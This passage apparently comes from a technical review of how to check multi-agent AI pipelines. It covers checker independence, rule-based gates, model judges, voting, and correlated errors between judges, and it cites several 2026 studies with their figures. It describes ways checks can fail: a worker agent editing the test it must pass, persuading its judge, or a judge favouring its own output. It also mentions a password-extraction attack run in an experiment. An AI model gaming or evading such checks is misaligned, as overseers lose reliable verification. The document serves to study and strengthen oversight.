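The sourcing rule calls for a check at the researcher's handoff. A checker with the annual report can compare the $500 million with its column heading and return the note before the analyst uses it. Later checkers can then concentrate on what each stage adds, with one recalculating the growth rate from the confirmed revenue figures and another comparing the writer's numbers with the analyst's. A final comparison with the filings is still useful for catching errors that enter late, as long as an agent or a person can correct the report. It is less useful if it tends to miss the same errors as the earlier checks.

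For the $100 spending limit, a final check would come too late, so the pipeline needs a running total and a check before each expense. It also needs a check before any other action that an agent can't undo, such as deleting files or sending an email, even when one stage's output is enough to reveal the violation.

Other whole-pipeline constraints, such as the sensitivity target in the sepsis task, require a test of the assembled program. Developers should run that test while there is still time to change the program. In a long project, they may need to assemble and test an unfinished version several times.

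Enforcing a rule against passing private data between agents requires checking every transfer. In the replayed AgentLeak runs, a filter on the final output did not reduce the leaks between agents.

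## What makes a checker independent

A reviewer protects a pipeline only if it can catch violations that the earlier stages missed. Adding a reviewer is not enough. Peer review and safety review did not reliably bring Srinivasan and colleagues' agent teams up to the level of single agents.

### Separation and access to the source

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a checker independent of a worker if three conditions hold:

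- the checker and the worker are separate objects;
- the checker does not read the worker's account of its work;
- the worker cannot change the checker's code.

The second condition keeps a worker from persuading its judge, and the third keeps it from rewriting the test it has to pass. Many developers put a validation step in the same code repository as the work. This meets only the first condition, because the validator often receives the agent's own summary, and an agent that can edit the repository can also edit the test.

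The reviewer in the financial report example can meet all three requirements. It is separate from the writer, it reads the finished draft without the writer's reasoning, and the writer can't alter its instructions. It still can't verify the $500 million, because nothing in the draft contradicts it. So a checker also needs access to evidence that the worker did not produce. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluators of long-running agents grade records in external systems, not the agent's narration. In this example, the reviewer needs a copy of the annual report that the researcher can't edit.

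The researcher's notes would be a poor substitute. If the reviewer compared the draft with the notes, the figures would match because both contain the researcher's mistake. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested when the party being judged supplied the value that the check relies on.

Two checkers can have access to the source, meet all of these conditions, and still make the same errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that their definition concerns structure and does not show that errors are uncorrelated.

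### Rules that run without a model

A program that applies fixed rules doesn't have a model's blind spots, although the person who wrote the rules may have their own. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system that puts such a program between agents to compare each handoff with a contract, which records what the workflow may do. Its seven gates validate the plan, validate each handoff, set how thorough the checks should be, hold agents to their roles, monitor their health, cut off agents that keep failing, and confirm that names and values stay the same across handoffs. Additional rules encode the contract's terms, such as price limits.

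In a demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount although the contract allows only 10%. The arithmetic is correct and the handoff is well formed, so without Maat the pipeline issues the invoice. Maat compares the two percentages and rejects the handoff.

Elina tested Maat in six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The 522 trials compared three settings: Maat switched off, issuing warnings, and halting the run. Elina corrupted data that the agents would treat as authoritative. A program then scored each run on seven checks. A justified halt earned full marks even though the workflow had delivered nothing, so the score measures avoided errors more than completed work.

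The first version of the paper reported gains in all six workflows. Elina later found that the scoring program had counted halts on correct work as successes, and then read all 94 halts by hand. Of these, 45 had stopped a planted defect, 13 had stopped a real defect that nobody had planted, one was a legitimate request for help, and 35 (37%) were false alarms. False alarms ended about one in five of the 174 runs that Maat could halt.

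| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change in score, unexplained halts left out | Change in score, unexplained halts counted as failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| E-commerce | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

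Neither estimate is quite fair. The more favourable one excludes the runs that false alarms spoiled, which leaves only 9 of the 25 hospital runs. The less favourable one counts 39 halts as failures, although the hand review found only 35 false alarms. In four of the six workflows, the results don't establish whether Maat helped.

Faults in Maat caused the false alarms. In 22 cases, a record of failures carried over from earlier trials and switched the checks to their strictest setting. Another fault in that setting made the checks overlook source information that the agents had supplied. In eight cases, Maat treated a correct empty answer, such as "no known allergies", as missing. Elina has since fixed the faults but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs. Her company keeps part of Maat's design private, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results.

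Rule-based checkers can also let bad work through. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this by using a program with no access to the checks to damage finished work, then counting how many damaged versions passed. They found 47 checks that would approve work even if the thing they were meant to examine was missing. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for the kinds of citation already in its reference list, so it never examined invented citations of other kinds. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged versions. They then accepted 23.3% of versions with new kinds of damage, so the earlier result had mostly shown that the repairs fitted that test.

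### What plan and answer checks add

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) compared rule-based checks with model judges inside one system. An agent had to answer questions by linking four facts scattered over 20 paragraphs. The rule-based checks tested for faults such as duplicate steps in a plan or an answer of the wrong type. The judges decided whether a plan would answer the question and whether the evidence supported an answer. The agent, planner and judges all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

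| Arrangement | Runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 0 |
| Planner, no checks | 10 | 0 |
| Rule-based answer checks, no planner | 10 | 8 |
| Planner, rule-based plan and answer checks | 10 | 1 |
| The same with model judges | 7 | 4 |

The pilot used only five questions, and the second pass with rule-based checks gave exactly the same results as the first, so "8 of 10" means four questions out of five. The setups with checks also had controls that stopped an agent from repeating an action. Since the unchecked agents failed largely by repeating themselves, those controls may explain much of the improvement.

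The plan judge helped only by accident. It rejected all five plans because they did not guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do. The system then stopped planning and performed as well as the setup without a planner. Across the recorded runs, rule-based checks made 24 rejections that led to eight corrections, while the judges made three rejections that led to one correction. In that one case, a judge caught a placeholder in place of an answer, which three lines of code were later enough to detect. Afoud and Wu suggest using judges while building a system and writing rules for the problems they repeatedly catch.

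In one failed run, every intermediate answer had the right type and appeared in the retrieved text, but one named the wrong person, and the later steps relied on it. The $500 million on page 12 would also pass those two checks.

### The same model in a fresh session

Tsui's experiments suggest that models find some errors more easily when the errors are outside their own replies, and a new session is an easy way to move them there. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, using 30 pieces of work in Korean (10 each of code, technical documents and presentation scripts). Each piece contained five planted errors, and the model reviewed it three times under each of four conditions.

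| What the reviewer saw | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The original request and the work, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The full conversation and an earlier review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did better than a second review in the original session (adjusted *p* = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over all three alternatives, but Song withdrew part of that claim after averaging across runs and excluding one whose records could not be verified. The remaining comparison is also flawed because the fresh-session reviews were in English and the others in Korean, and the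 scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors.

The reviewer working in a fresh session still missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors. Song's own manuscript shows one reason. A fresh session found 15 errors in the draft but overlooked wrong or invented author names in 7 of its 15 references. A later session that focused on the references found them. Song suggests that models seldom question citations because they can't verify them without outside tools. Clearing the earlier conversation doesn't give the model the sources it needs to check them.

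Other studies do find that models are lenient with their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that a model judges the same action differently when the context implies that the model took it, most of all for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged the handling of customer complaints, and each favoured its own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

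Some of this apparent favouritism may be inability. A judge that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for a similarly capable model's wrong answers. A developer might remove favouritism by hiding who wrote a draft, but that wouldn't help a reviewer that can't recognise the error.

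### Checkers that vote

Several copies of a model can also vote. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol tested a method they call repeated checking with regeneration. One model writes an answer, and *n* identical checkers vote on it. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the model writes a new one.

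Suppose that each checker approves an answer with probability *a*, independently of the others. The chance that the answer passes is

*P*(*a*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*^*i* (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers from *n*. If a share *b* of all answers is bad, and checkers approve bad and good answers with probabilities *a*_b and *a*_g, the share of released answers that is bad is

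*bP*(*a*_b) / [*bP*(*a*_b) + (1 − *b*)*P*(*a*_g)].

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, then a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. Checkers approved 72.9% of its right answers and 20.6% of its wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the released answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of one unchecked answer. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo had to keep a password secret from an attacker. It revealed the password in 11 of 50 trials (22%), but with six checkers, only 3.2% of the released answers revealed it.

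Watts and Sokol state that release required four approvals, but their formula gives their predicted failure rates (15.5% and 2.2%) only with a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, it gives about 3.7% and 0.4%. The experiments probably used a threshold of three.

The password experiment also suggests that the checkers' errors were not independent. The system released 32 unsafe answers and rejected 136, so 19% of them got past six checkers. With independent votes and a threshold of three, the formula gives only about 8%. Most of the checkers seem to have missed some of the same unsafe answers.

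Watts and Sokol prove that failures fall exponentially as more resources go to checkers, provided the answer most likely to be approved is safe. If that answer is unsafe, stricter voting selects for it. In the financial report example, checkers without the annual report might approve "$500 million" as readily as "$460 million", and voting would then leave the failure rate unchanged.

### The effect of shared blind spots

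Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of violations. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

Now suppose that both always miss the same 10% of violations, perhaps figures from a document that neither can open, and that their errors on the other 90% are independent. To miss 20% overall, each must miss one ninth of that 90%. Together they miss

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² = 11.1%.

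Adding a third checker with the same blind spot lowers the combined miss rate only to 10.1%, and adding more like it never brings the rate below 10%. If the third checker could instead open the document, missed 20% of violations and erred independently of the other two, the rate would fall to 2.2%.

The two checkers in this example have an error correlation of 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that same average among six leading models that had to pick the better of two responses. They convert *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent judges:

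*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The table gives results for 400 pairs of responses from one benchmark. The group of ten consists of five small open models, each prompted in two styles.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
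| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using a checker from another company does not make it independent, because leading models from different companies shared errors (0.42) about as much as the Gemini models did (0.40).

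Leading and small models shared far fewer errors (0.07), so mixing them added independent evidence. But a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was still the most accurate on this benchmark, while the mixed group did best on a second benchmark, about safety. An independent checker that is often wrong may be less useful than an accurate one with some shared errors.

Older evidence from many more models supports this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models and found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges overrated weaker models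 because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, although unstated conventions or disagreements among the human raters could explain some of them. All of these results concern quiz answers, ratings and preferences. The judges in these studies never compared a figure with its source page, a check that might remove many of the shared errors.

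### What stricter checking costs

Rule-based checkers can enforce only constraints that someone can write as tests, so Maat will pass a fluent falsehood that breaks none of its rules. Elina and Bhardwaj et al. measured how well checks enforce existing rules, but not what share of the constraints in real pipelines could be written as rules.

Where a constraint needs judgement, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that a rule-based check and a model judge must both approve the work. Adding the judge can't let more bad work through, because the work must still pass the rule even if an attacker persuades the judge. The only errors the judge can add are wrong rejections. For anything the rule doesn't cover, however, the pipeline relies on the judge alone, which may share the agents' blind spots.

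False alarms halted good work in about a fifth of the runs that Maat could halt. Model reviewers may raise even more false alarms. In Song's experiment, 68.5% of the fresh-session findings matched no planted error, though some may have been real errors that nobody planted. An agent that acted on all of them would probably rewrite much sound work. Elina advises running a new contract in warning mode first, so the operator can see what it would have blocked.

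The least tested objection is that agents become careless when they know a checker will follow. None of these studies compared the early stages' work with and without that knowledge. Shehata and Li came closest, finding that telling a model about one silent auditor rarely changed its accuracy.

The more violations a checker catches, the more carelessness by the agents it can offset. A checker that catches 80% of violations still leaves fewer in the final work than before, unless the agents produce at least five times as many. One that catches 27%, the share of planted errors that Song's fresh sessions found, would lose its benefit if the agents' violation rate rose from 10% to just under 14%.
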